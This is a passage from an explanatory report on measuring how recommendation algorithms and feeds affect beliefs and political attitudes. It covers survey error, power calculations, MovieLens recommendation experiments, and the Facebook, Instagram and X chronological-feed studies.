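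The effect on voting intentions did not replicate in Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a similar study before the 2015 presidential election. In person, 56 participants noticed 40% of the alterations, and none changed their voting intention. Online, 3,106 participants noticed 45% of the alterations. Voting intentions changed for 5% of the treatment group and 3.9% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

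Researchers in these studies deceived people about their own answers, which feeds do not do, so the results provide little evidence of how often feeds change attitudes. But people who don't notice, minutes later, that their answer was altered are unlikely to remember accurately what they thought six months ago, so researchers need a record of the earlier answer. They should also be careful about asking for reasons between two measurements, since giving reasons can itself change an attitude.

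### What people can report

Doubts about introspection mostly concern whether people know the causes of what they think and do. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own sensations, emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. A user can report that they felt angry after reading a post, that they are bored, or that they regret spending the last hour on the app. Such regret is a good reason for a platform to change its feed, even if the hour didn't change the user's beliefs. But reports of regret can't replace a measure of belief, because people may be happy with a feed that has misled them.

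People can also be right about what changed them, particularly when the cause is memorable and plausible. Someone who gave up meat the day after watching a documentary about slaughterhouses probably knows why. They are less likely to notice the combined effect of hundreds of posts they have forgotten.

Even reports about one's own behaviour can be inaccurate. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies...* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that both recorded people's media use and asked them about it, and found that the two measures agreed only moderately. People struggle to recall frequent, routine behaviour, so their answers show how much they think they use their phones. A log is clearly the better measure of time spent on an app. This finding doesn't transfer directly to beliefs, because no log records what a person believes.

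### Which errors bias a comparison between groups

Asking "Is crime rising?" avoids the problem of self-diagnosis, but the answers still contain errors. In a randomised experiment,

difference in average answers = difference in average beliefs + difference in average errors.

An error that is equally common in both groups cancels out when the groups are compared, apart from chance differences. An error biases the comparison if the feed itself affects it.

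| Source of error | If it affects both groups equally | How it could affect one group more |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable answers: people without a settled view answer differently from day to day | Adds noise | A recent post may be on people's minds in one group, though it hasn't changed their settled view |
| Question wording | Shifts both averages | People who see extreme posts may come to use words such as "moderate" differently |
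| Social desirability: people give answers that make them look good | Shifts both averages | A feed may change what people think they can acceptably say |
| Partisan cheerleading: people answer to support their party | Exaggerates differences between parties in both groups | A more political feed may encourage more cheerleading |
| Demand effects: people guess what the researcher expects and answer accordingly | Shifts both averages | People who know which feed they have may guess what it should do to them |
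| Repeated surveying: an earlier survey alters later answers | Shifts both averages | A question about immigration may make people notice posts on it, and one feed may have more of them |
| Dropout | Makes the sample less representative | One feed may drive away people with particular views |

#### Cheerleading

In *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) showed Americans small declines in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. The question mentioned either President Obama or the Republican Congress. On a scale where "better" scores 100 and "worse" scores 0, people rated the same figures 5 to 10 points lower when the question named the opposing party.

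People who play down good news under an opposing party may sincerely find it less impressive, or they may know it is good and refuse to say so. Researchers can help tell these apart by paying for correct answers to factual questions. John Bullock and colleagues reported in 2015 that small payments for correct answers, and for admitting ignorance, sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. This suggests that much of the gap came from people not giving their best guess. If a feed widens the gap only when correct answers are unpaid, it has probably changed what people say more than what they believe.

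#### Demand effects

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five earlier experiments with over 12,000 participants and told some of them, chosen at random, what the researchers expected to find. This information did not change the results. Even offering people money to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently shift their answers in that direction.

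*Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses Gaurav Sood's less comforting explanation that participants pay too little attention to act on a researcher's expectations. If he is right, the inattention that prevents demand effects in online surveys also makes the answers noisy. Demand effects may also be more of a concern in feed experiments, because people who have spent weeks on an unfamiliar feed have had plenty of time to think about what the study is for.

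Researchers can measure how much demand could matter by creating it on purpose, as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) propose in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. Suppose the average rating of how fast crime is rising is 52 with feed A and 50 with feed B. If telling people that the researchers hope for a high or a low rating moves their answers by 1 point either way, then ordinary demand effects should be no larger than that. The true effect then lies between 0, if demand raised A's average by 1 and lowered B's by 1, and 4, if it did the reverse. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of this research, concludes that good design is normally enough and that such bounds work well where doubts remain.

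Blinding is part of good design. Researchers can avoid telling participants which feed they have, and can mix questions about crime with questions on unrelated subjects. Complete blinding is hard because participants can recognise a chronological feed from the order of the post times. A separate survey with no visible link to the feed experiment gives participants less reason to connect the two.

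#### Earlier surveys and dropout

A survey before the experiment is useful, as the sample-size calculations below show, but it may influence later answers. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* discusses a 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, which found little distortion and recommended asking people both before and after whenever possible. That advice is based on six experiments with convenience samples, which included many practised survey-takers. A research team can check its own study by leaving out the first survey for some randomly chosen people in each group. If the feed has the same effect on them as on everyone else, the first survey probably didn't distort the results.

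Dropout is more dangerous because it undoes the random assignment. Suppose half of each group puts the chance that crime is rising at 60% and half at 40%, and neither feed changes anyone's mind. If feed B annoys a fifth of the people who said 60% so much that they leave the study, the average among those who remain in group B falls to 48.9%, while group A's stays at 50%. The standard deviation is 10 points, so the researchers would find an effect of 0.11 standard deviations where there was none. The effect on attitudes that Gauthier and colleagues found on X was about the same size.

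As with activity logs, comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones would reveal this mistake, but it would not help if people left because the feed had changed them. In that case, researchers can calculate how much the result would change under extreme assumptions about the missing answers. In Rieznik and colleagues' online experiment, 33% of the treatment group and 27% of the control group dropped out. The researchers considered this gap too small to matter much for their results, but a gap of that size could matter for an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

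### How many people a survey needs

Errors that cancel out on average still make an effect harder to detect. Researchers commonly plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. An effect half as large needs four times as many people.

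| True effect | Measurement | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | One survey, no random error in the answers | 1,568 |
| 0.03 | One survey, no random error in the answers | about 17,400 |
| 0.10 | One survey, reliability 0.64 | 2,450 |
| 0.10 | Surveys before and after, answers correlated at 0.8 | about 564 |

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. The rest is noise, which widens the spread of answers and makes the effect look smaller in standard deviations. The measured effect is the true effect multiplied by the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.64, an effect of 0.10 shrinks to 0.08, and detecting it with 80% power at the two-sided 5% significance level takes 15.68 / 0.08², or 2,450, people per group.

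Researchers need fewer people if they also have each person's earlier answer, because it predicts much of the later one. If the two answers correlate at ρ, adjusting for the earlier one multiplies the required sample size by (1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.8, researchers need 36% as many people, or about 564 instead of 1,568.

Noisy questions limit this saving because they weaken the correlation between the earlier and later answers. If the reliability is 0.64 and the errors on the two occasions are independent, the correlation is at most 0.64, even if nobody's belief has changed. Adjusting for the earlier answer then reduces 2,450 to about 1,450 at best.

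Researchers can reduce noise by asking several questions about the same belief and averaging the answers. Four equally good questions, each with a reliability of 0.64 and independent errors, give a scale with a reliability of 0.88. With this scale, the study needs about 1,790 people per group, or as few as 410 if everyone also answers beforehand. Adding three questions usually costs much less than recruiting another thousand participants.

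The questions in a scale need to measure beliefs that change together. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, found that changing one political attitude can leave related ones unchanged, even among people whose attitudes normally go together. If a feed changes only beliefs about crime, a scale that also covers immigration and taxes will understate the change.

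The required sample grows further when some people don't use their assigned feed. In the earlier example, 15% of each group used the other feed, which shrank a 10-point effect to 7 points and would roughly double the sample needed.

Careless and automated respondents have a similar effect. Programs built on language models can fill in online questionnaires, including questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. If such programs make up a fifth of each group and their answers don't depend on any feed, an effect of 0.10 shrinks to about 0.08. Their answers may look sensible, so researchers can't rely on nonsensical answers to identify them. Recruiting people through established platform accounts, and checking that those accounts are in use, makes it harder for programs to get in.

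### When and where to ask

An answer given right after someone has scrolled through a feed may reflect a passing mood or a post still on their mind. A follow-up some weeks later is better evidence of a lasting belief. Strandberg and colleagues mention an experiment on choices between faces in which false feedback changed people's preferences in the short term, but not a week later. With a longer wait, though, more people drop out, and those on the old feed may see the same claims elsewhere.

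Researchers can also place questions in the feed itself, as they did in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a set of experiments on new ways of ranking posts. A question next to a post is useful for immediate experiences because people don't have to remember them. It is less suitable for lasting beliefs because the surrounding posts can sway the answer. People who scroll more see more questions, so if one feed keeps casual users scrolling for longer, they will give a larger share of the answers in that feed, even though the researchers assigned the feeds at random. Researchers can avoid this by inviting everyone to answer the same number of questions, whether or not they open the app.

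### Paying for accurate beliefs

Paying for correct answers works for yes-or-no facts, but researchers often want to know how confident people are. A scoring rule can make it worthwhile to report the exact probability that one believes. Suppose a user states a probability r that recorded crime rose last year, and the researchers then check the official figures. They pay

$10 × (1 − (1 − r)²) if crime rose, and $10 × (1 − r²) if it did not.

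A user who thinks there is a 70% chance that crime rose earns $7.90 on average by reporting 70%, but only $7.00 by claiming to be certain that it rose. If a user whose true belief is p reports r instead, their average payment falls by $10 × (r − p)², so users earn the most on average by reporting what they believe.

The incentive does little to deter small exaggerations. Saying 80% instead of 70% costs only 10 cents, which some people would give up to make a political point. People who dislike risk may also move their answers towards 50%, where the payment is the same whichever answer is correct. Payment also encourages people to look up the answer. If they do, the survey measures what they can find rather than what they believed while scrolling. A time limit helps prevent this.

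Researchers can also pay people for accurate answers only when there is a fact to check them against. They can do this for last year's crime rate, but no official figure can show whether immigration is good for the country or how much someone enjoys cycling videos. For preferences, they can instead make the answers affect what people receive, such as by giving them one of the films they ranked highly.

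## Experiments on ratings and on beliefs about items

Some recommenders display a predicted rating next to each item, such as 4.2 stars for a film. Researchers can alter that number at random and see whether people's own ratings shift in the same direction. Nothing else about the item changes, so this is a simple way to test whether a recommender affects self-reports.

### Changing the predicted rating

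In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2003), Dan Cosley and colleagues asked MovieLens users to rate films they had already rated. Users were fairly consistent when they saw no prediction. When the researchers displayed a "prediction" one star above or below a user's original rating, the new rating tended to move in the same direction.

These users were remembering films they had seen some time before. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, tested judgments that people made straight after the experience. In one laboratory experiment, participants saw an invented high or low predicted rating for a television programme, then watched and rated it. Those who had seen the high prediction gave higher ratings. In another, the researchers raised or lowered the predicted ratings of jokes by varying amounts. Participants' own ratings moved in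 the same direction, by roughly a third of a star for each star added or removed.

Psychologists call the pull of a displayed number on a later judgment anchoring. A rating could move for at least three reasons:

- **Changed enjoyment.** Someone who expects a funny programme may laugh more.
- **Changed use of the scale.** Someone who quite liked the programme may not know whether that means 3 stars or 4, and the display suggests an answer.
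- **Deference.** Someone may assume that the system knows better, or that the researcher wants agreement.

The effect depended on how reliable participants thought the recommender was, so the number itself was probably not the whole cause. This doesn't show that participants' enjoyment changed, because people would also defer more to a system they thought was reliable. Researchers could test for a change in enjoyment by offering participants a choice between another episode and a different programme, instead of asking for star ratings.

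In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), Adomavicius and colleagues later tested whether higher ratings would also make people willing to pay more. They attached random star ratings to songs and asked participants how much they would pay for each one. An extra star raised that amount by about 12 to 17%.

Deferring to a rating costs people money when they have to pay, so the result is better evidence than a change in the ratings they give. It still doesn't show that anyone's taste in music changed. A person who trusts the star ratings will pay more because they believe the song is better, and anchoring can also affect what people will pay. In a 2003 experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number before bidding on goods such as wine and chocolates, and those with higher digits bid more.

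### Randomising films instead of people

Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, asked MovieLens users what they expected of films they had not seen, then tracked which ones they watched. The experiment ran from March to October 2021. The researchers invited 4,572 active users, and 1,452 enrolled. The main analysis covers the 1,006 who completed at least one survey and stayed for at least a week.

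Each user got every treatment, but for different films. The researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings for that user and put them in order. They then split each run of three neighbouring films at random between three sets of 250:

- The **control set** appeared in neither the surveys nor the recommendations.
- The **survey-only set** could appear in the surveys, but MovieLens did not recommend these films.
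- The **recommendation set** could appear in both.

The three sets therefore had almost the same predicted ratings. Comparing films within one person also removes differences between people, such as how much free time they have. However, users have limited time to watch films. If a recommended film replaces another one, the user watches more from the recommendation set without watching more films overall.

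#### Asking about unseen films

On days when they visited the site, users received a survey about ten films, which they could postpone until their next visit. The survey showed each film's title and poster but not its predicted rating. Users who had not seen a film stated the rating they expected to give it, on the site's usual scale of up to five stars, and how certain they were, on a five-point scale. The researchers converted certainty into an uncertainty score from 0 to 1.

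After the survey, the home page displayed eight "top picks" from the recommendation set, with their predicted ratings. The survey had asked about two of these films and about two similar films from the survey-only set. The next survey asked about those four films again, so the researchers could compare how beliefs changed with and without a recommendation.

Aridor and colleagues did not pay for accurate answers, arguing that users had no reason to mislead a non-commercial site that uses their answers to help them. The answers also look sensible, since for 402 films that users went on to rate, expected and actual ratings were about the same on average, and the errors were larger where users had said they were uncertain. But both ratings are self-reports by the same person, and some users may have remembered their earlier answer when they gave the later one.

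#### Recording what people watched

MovieLens does not stream films, so the researchers relied on users to report what they had watched. Their simpler measure counts any film that a user rated during the study. The stricter one also requires evidence that the viewing was recent, meaning that the user had either previously marked the film as unseen or given an approximate viewing date within the study.

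The simpler measure is flawed because the survey collected ratings for listed films that users had already seen, and control films never appeared in it. Recommendations could cause a milder version of the same problem, since a poster on the home page may remind people to log a film they have already watched.

### Noticing a film or learning about it

A recommendation can make someone think of a film they would otherwise have overlooked, and it can also give them reason to think they will probably like it. Asking someone about a film should only bring it to mind, so the researchers used the survey-only set to estimate the effect of noticing a film.

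The table gives the percentage of control films that users watched, followed by the increases in percentage points. "Films used" means the films that appeared in a survey or recommendation, plus the other films in their groups of three.

| Films | Measure of viewing | Control set | Added by the survey | Further increase from recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | Simpler | 0.7% | +0.3 | +0.6 |
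| All 750 | Stricter | 0.7% | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| Films used | Simpler | 1.2% | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| Films used | Stricter | 1.2% | +0.2 | +1.8 |

In the last row, users watched about 3.2% of the recommended films, compared with 1.4% of the survey-only films. Across all 750 films, an increase of 0.8 percentage points is equivalent to two more films per user from a set of 250. All these effects are statistically significant.

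The split between noticing and informing depends heavily on the measure. The effect of recommendation beyond noticing accounts for 90% of the combined increase in the last row, but only 54% in the row above. The survey collected old viewings, which probably explain much of the gap, so the stricter measure is more credible here.

Aridor and colleagues attribute the further increase mainly to information, but a recommendation also draws more attention to a film than a survey does. A user might see a film's poster once or twice in a questionnaire, whereas a top pick appears at the top of the home page when they are deciding what to watch. They can also click on it for a trailer and synopsis, which the survey did not allow. Some of the increase attributed to information may therefore come from this extra attention.

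Visits to a film's details page provide separate evidence that people learned something. For films in the surveys, recommendation raised the chance of a later visit by 4.5 percentage points from a baseline of 1.2%. Being in the survey-only set had no detectable effect on visits.

### How much beliefs changed

On average, recommending a film had no detectable effect on either belief. The researchers found an effect only when they allowed it to vary with how uncertain the user had been beforehand.

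| Belief | Average effect | User was fully certain | User was as uncertain as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, from 0 to 1 | −0.004 | +0.017 | −0.017 |
| Gap between the user's expected rating and the site's prediction, in stars | −0.015 | +0.046 | −0.055 |

The difference between certain and uncertain users is statistically significant for both beliefs, but the changes are tiny. One step on the five-point certainty scale is 0.25, so the most uncertain users moved by about a fifteenth of a step.

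This does not contradict the result of Cosley and colleagues, because they had people rate films they had already seen, with the prediction displayed during the rating. Anchoring could still play a part, since a user who had noticed 4.2 stars on the home page might give a similar rating in the next survey. That answer would reflect a changed belief if the user trusted the number, and otherwise only a memory of it.

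Opening the details page was associated with larger changes. Users who opened it between surveys reported uncertainty 0.055 lower than others, and their expected ratings were 0.19 stars closer to the prediction. The researchers randomised recommendations but not clicks, so part of this difference may be due to the kind of film people want to read more about.

A later version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), gives the informational explanation more weight. It concludes that information matters more than getting people to consider a film, and that recommendations drive viewing by shaping beliefs, particularly among less experienced users. This fits the pattern in the table if less experienced users are also less certain. However, even these users had more than 100 ratings, which they needed to qualify for the experiment.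 The experiment also did not randomise experience, so less experienced users may differ from the others in other ways, such as age or taste.

### From a changed belief to a viewing

The informational explanation has two links. Recommendation changes a belief, and the changed belief makes the person watch the film. When a cause works through an intermediate variable like this, statisticians call it mediation. In the simplest case,

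effect through belief = (effect of recommendation on belief) × (effect of belief on viewing).

Random assignment identifies the first factor. It does not identify the second, because the researchers did not randomise what people believed.

Aridor and colleagues estimated the second link by comparing films in the survey-only set. With the stricter measure, an expected rating one star higher was associated with a 1.0-point higher chance of viewing. Maximum uncertainty, compared with none, was associated with a 2.3-point lower chance. They acknowledge that this tests association, and take the causal direction as "self-evident" from economic theory and the patterns in the data.

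People surely prefer to watch films they expect to enjoy, but the size of the effect is much less clear because other things can affect both expectations and viewing. For example, if a friend praises a film and suggests watching it together, the user will expect more of it and will also have company. A film's popularity probably affects both too. In the MovieLens data, users expected more of popular films and were more certain about them, and such films are probably easier to find on streaming services. The comparison adjusts for fixed differences between users but not for a film's popularity.

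To interpret the product causally, researchers have to assume that nothing of this kind remains after their adjustments. They also have to rule out or measure any other effect of the recommendation that influences both belief and viewing. For example, someone who clicks on a recommended film and watches its trailer may expect more of the film, and may also get its theme tune stuck in their head.

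#### Whether the numbers fit

If both associations are causal, then based on the published estimates, the average fall in uncertainty of 0.004 would raise viewing by about 0.01 percentage points, and the increase of 0.015 stars in expected rating would add about 0.015 points. Recommendation raised viewing of films in the surveys by 1.2 points, so the measured changes in belief would account for around 0.02 points, or only about 2% of the effect.

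This is probably an underestimate, for reasons that favour the researchers' explanation. They could measure a user's second belief about a film only if the user had not yet watched it. Recommendation added fewer than two viewings per hundred films, but those may be the films for which beliefs changed most. If expected ratings rose from 3 stars to 4.5 for only two films in a hundred, and the user watched both before the next survey, the survey would show no change. The analysis of expected ratings also measures distance from the site's prediction. If recommendation raised all expectations, users who already expected more than the prediction would move further from it, which would cancel out some of the change.

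However, recommendation increased viewing most for films that users were already certain about. For a film with an expected rating of 3.5 stars, the estimates with the stricter measure imply an increase of about 2.8 percentage points at full certainty and 0.4 points at maximum uncertainty. If information about quality were the main cause, we would expect the opposite, because uncertain users have more to learn and their beliefs were the ones that changed. A reminder effect would better explain this pattern, since people who are sure they would like a film may only need to see it on the home page at the right moment.

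The experiment therefore provides strong evidence that recommendations changed what users reported watching, and weaker evidence that they changed some beliefs. It remains unclear how much of the change in reported viewing resulted from changes in beliefs.

A follow-up could combine this design with the one that Cosley and colleagues used. MovieLens could recommend the same set of films to everyone but randomly raise or lower the displayed predicted ratings by half a star. Each film would appear in the same place on the page whichever rating was shown, so differences in viewing would come from the displayed rating. Researchers would still need to assume that this rating affected viewing only by changing what people expected, and not, for instance, by drawing their attention to the film.

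### The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset

Surveys like these are tiring, and users in the experiment completed only about four each. In *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) tried a less tiring method that could run continuously. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens showed eight films in the second row of its home page and asked users what they expected of any they hadn't seen.

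Of the users who saw the site's requests for their beliefs, 19,182 never answered and 3,199 answered at least once. The site made about 3 million requests and received 28,457 beliefs, a response rate of just under 1%. Among users who answered at least once, the median user responded to about 3% of requests. These users may be unusually keen on films or unusually confident in their opinions, so their beliefs may not represent those of other users.

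The researchers found little sign of selection by film, since response rates were not significantly related to a film's popularity or to how much other users disagreed about it. But people could still skip films they have no opinion on, and those are the films where recommendations seem to affect beliefs.

Coverage of films is also partial, with answers for 7,518 films and fewer than four answers per film on average. The researchers began with a monthly pool of about 10,000 films and cut it to about 1,100 in July 2023 after seeing how few people responded. They deliberately favoured popular films when choosing the pool. Predicting what a typical user expects of an obscure documentary therefore requires extrapolating from other films and other people.

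For the average user, only 9.5% of the recorded beliefs were about films that appeared in their recommendations. Aridor and colleagues acknowledge that the data are weakest for studying how recommendations change beliefs. MovieLens kept using its normal algorithm during the collection and did not randomly withhold films, so a difference in beliefs about recommended and other films could reflect how the algorithm chose which films to recommend. The dataset is better suited to predicting what people expect before they receive a recommendation.

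Streaming services, by contrast, record viewing directly and have far more users. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a Netflix experiment with 8.5 million users in which better recommendations increased total viewing and made users rely on recommendations more. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues) uses a choice model to estimate how much Netflix's recommendations add to viewing. The study did not ask users about their beliefs. Its model assumes that exposure is as good as random after accounting for recorded traits of the user, the title and the situation. A streaming service could remove much of the uncertainty about MovieLens by surveying a small random sample of viewers about titles it had randomly recommended or withheld.

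### From films to political beliefs

A user's belief about a film is a prediction of how much they will enjoy it. The site's predicted rating is direct evidence about that enjoyment, and the user can check the prediction by watching the film. A feed that promotes a video about crime does not predict whether crime is rising, so any effect on beliefs about crime rates would have to come mostly from the video itself or from the impression that many people are talking about crime.

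People also have less at stake in their beliefs about films than in their political beliefs, which are often tied to a group. Political beliefs may be more stable for that reason, or people may be less willing to admit that theirs have changed. The small effects on MovieLens are therefore a poor guide to the effects of a political feed, which could be larger or smaller.

The experimental design transfers to other recommenders better than the numerical results do, provided that changing one belief doesn't change the others being measured. Researchers could randomly choose which of several unrelated factual claims appear in a person's feed, and ask about all of them before and after. This would be harder with broad beliefs. A video about burglary may also change what someone thinks about violent crime, so claims about violent crime would no longer be a reliable comparison. On MovieLens, Aridor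 and colleagues found no sign that recommending one film made users more certain about similar films. Users were more certain about films that resembled ones they had already watched, which suggests that such spillovers come more from the content than from the recommendation. In a political feed, people usually see the content as soon as the recommender selects it, so selecting an item could produce these spillovers.

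## Experiments that switch a platform's ranking on or off

Researchers can test whether a feed's ranking algorithm changes users' political attitudes by replacing it for a random group of users and surveying everyone afterwards. Two large experiments compared platforms' usual algorithms with a chronological feed. On Facebook and Instagram in 2020, removing the algorithm had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Removing it on X in 2023 had no detectable effect either, but introducing it to people who had been using the chronological feed made their opinions more conservative.

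### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues reported the earlier experiment in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). The team included researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the US presidential election, randomly chosen users saw the newest posts first while a control group kept the usual ranking. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports samples of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users.

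The researchers expected the chronological feed to reduce polarization. They also expected it to reduce political participation and knowledge of the campaign (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

People with chronological feeds used the platforms much less. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the control group spent 73% more time each day than the average monthly user in the US, while the chronological group spent only 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about 21% less time than the control group. Some of the difference went to other services. Iyer reports an extra 2.2 hours on TikTok and 5.6 hours on YouTube over the whole study. Both services have their own recommenders, so the experiment did not simply compare people with and without algorithms.

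The chronological feed also changed what people saw. The changes in this table are relative to the average share.

| Content | Share of Facebook feeds | Change on Facebook | Share of Instagram feeds | Change on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | no decrease |

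The 68.8% increase raised untrustworthy sources from 2.6% to only about 4.4% of the Facebook feed. In Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies*, an expert argues that Facebook's pool of posts works only with some ranking, because without it people would see posts from every group they had joined and nothing would limit posts from users who post constantly.

Despite these differences, the chronological feed did not significantly change issue polarization, affective polarization (the gap between warmth towards one's own party and towards the other), political knowledge or other key attitudes. The samples were large enough to detect an effect on affective polarization as small as about 0.03 standard deviations.

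The same project tested two other changes to Facebook's feed. The University of Texas at Austin reports that removing reshared posts cut political news by more than half and reduced people's knowledge of the news, but did not significantly affect polarization or other political attitudes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2% for a randomly selected subset of the 23,377 users in the study and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

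Parts of a ranking change can affect attitudes even when the change as a whole shows no effect. The chronological feed on Facebook showed people more untrustworthy content and less incivility, which could have pushed attitudes in opposite directions. Most of the participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so ranking still affected what those friends saw and passed on. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that three months might be too short, that people had already used these platforms for years, or that people also got information elsewhere.

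### Facebook's emergency changes

The control group's feed changed during the experiment because Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" adjustments to Facebook's ranking, designed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, criticised the 2023 paper for not reporting these adjustments. Readers might conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation, when part of the protection came from emergency measures.

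To estimate the effect of these measures, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset of links that people had viewed on Facebook. The share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with the algorithmic feed than with the chronological one. The table shows the same gap as a 68.8% increase from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one.

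If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown 0.591 / 0.76, or about 78%, as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed. That is 22% less, instead of 41% less. This correction is uncertain because the experiment began almost six weeks before the drop and the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. The critics rated news outlets, whereas Guess and colleagues counted every post from sources with two or more misinformation reports. The drop is also a comparison over time, so a change in the news could have affected its size. For instance, a surge in false claims about the election would have hidden part of the effect of the emergency changes.

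Meta's changes did not undo the random assignment, so the experiment still estimates the effect of replacing the algorithm Facebook was running at that time with a chronological feed. It is weaker evidence about the effect of replacing Facebook's ordinary algorithm. If the ordinary algorithm promoted more misleading content, replacing it might have changed attitudes more.

Courthouse News reports that *Science* published a reply from the original researchers alongside the criticism. They had acknowledged in their 2023 paper that results might differ with a different alternative to the usual ranking, but that caveat is about the treatment group's feed, and the dispute is about the control group's. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly announced changes to its algorithm but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

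### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X included people who were not already using the algorithmic feed. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological one, so the researchers could assign feeds without the company's help.

The polling firm YouGov contacted 13,265 members of its US panel. In July 2023, 6,043 people who used X at least several times a month completed the first survey, and 4,965 of them completed the second in August or September, after an average of about seven weeks. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on the assigned feed and returning for the second survey. They were still using that feed when they answered the second survey, so the experiment has no measurements from after the assignment ended.

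People fell into four groups, based on the feed they had used before and the feed they were randomly assigned. The table shows each group's average answers at the end of the experiment. The figures for policy priorities are average scores, where 100% means a person fully shared the priorities common among Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other figures are percentages of people.

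| Feed before the experiment | Assigned feed | People | Republican policy priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 626 | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 580 | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 1,918 | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 1,841 | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

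Among people who had been on the chronological feed, being assigned to the algorithmic feed raised the score for Republican priorities by 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). It also raised the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2), and the share with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). Among people who had been on the algorithmic feed, being assigned to the chronological one changed each figure by about a point or less, and none of these differences was significant.

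Gauthier and colleagues also combined related questions and expressed effects in standard deviations, after adjusting for participants' earlier characteristics. For political attitudes, positive values mean more conservative or pro-Kremlin views.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04 |
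| Trump investigations | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| War in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Neither switch significantly affected partisanship or affective polarization. These estimates were fairly precise because the researchers had asked the same questions in the first survey and could adjust for earlier answers. They asked about policies and current events only at the end, so they couldn't measure how any individual's view of the Trump investigations changed.

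A person can come to worry more about immigration without changing party or disliking the other side more. In Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, researcher Judith Möller calls the effects small but statistically significant, and says they don't show that media content can fundamentally alter political attitudes.

The difference in measured outcomes also matters when comparing X with Facebook. Polarization measures record the distance between two sides, so if Democrats and Republicans both became more conservative by the same amount, a study of polarization alone would not detect the shift.

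### How reliable the attitude effects are

A significant effect in one direction and a non-significant one in the other do not prove that the two effects differ, but the combined index allows a rough test. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm moved attitudes by an estimated +0.12 standard deviations among people who had not been using it and −0.02 among those who had. The published estimates imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24 for the difference of 0.14, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the asymmetry.

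The interval for the effect of switching the algorithm off runs from about −0.03 to +0.06, which is narrow enough to show that seven weeks without the algorithm did not reverse a shift of 0.12.

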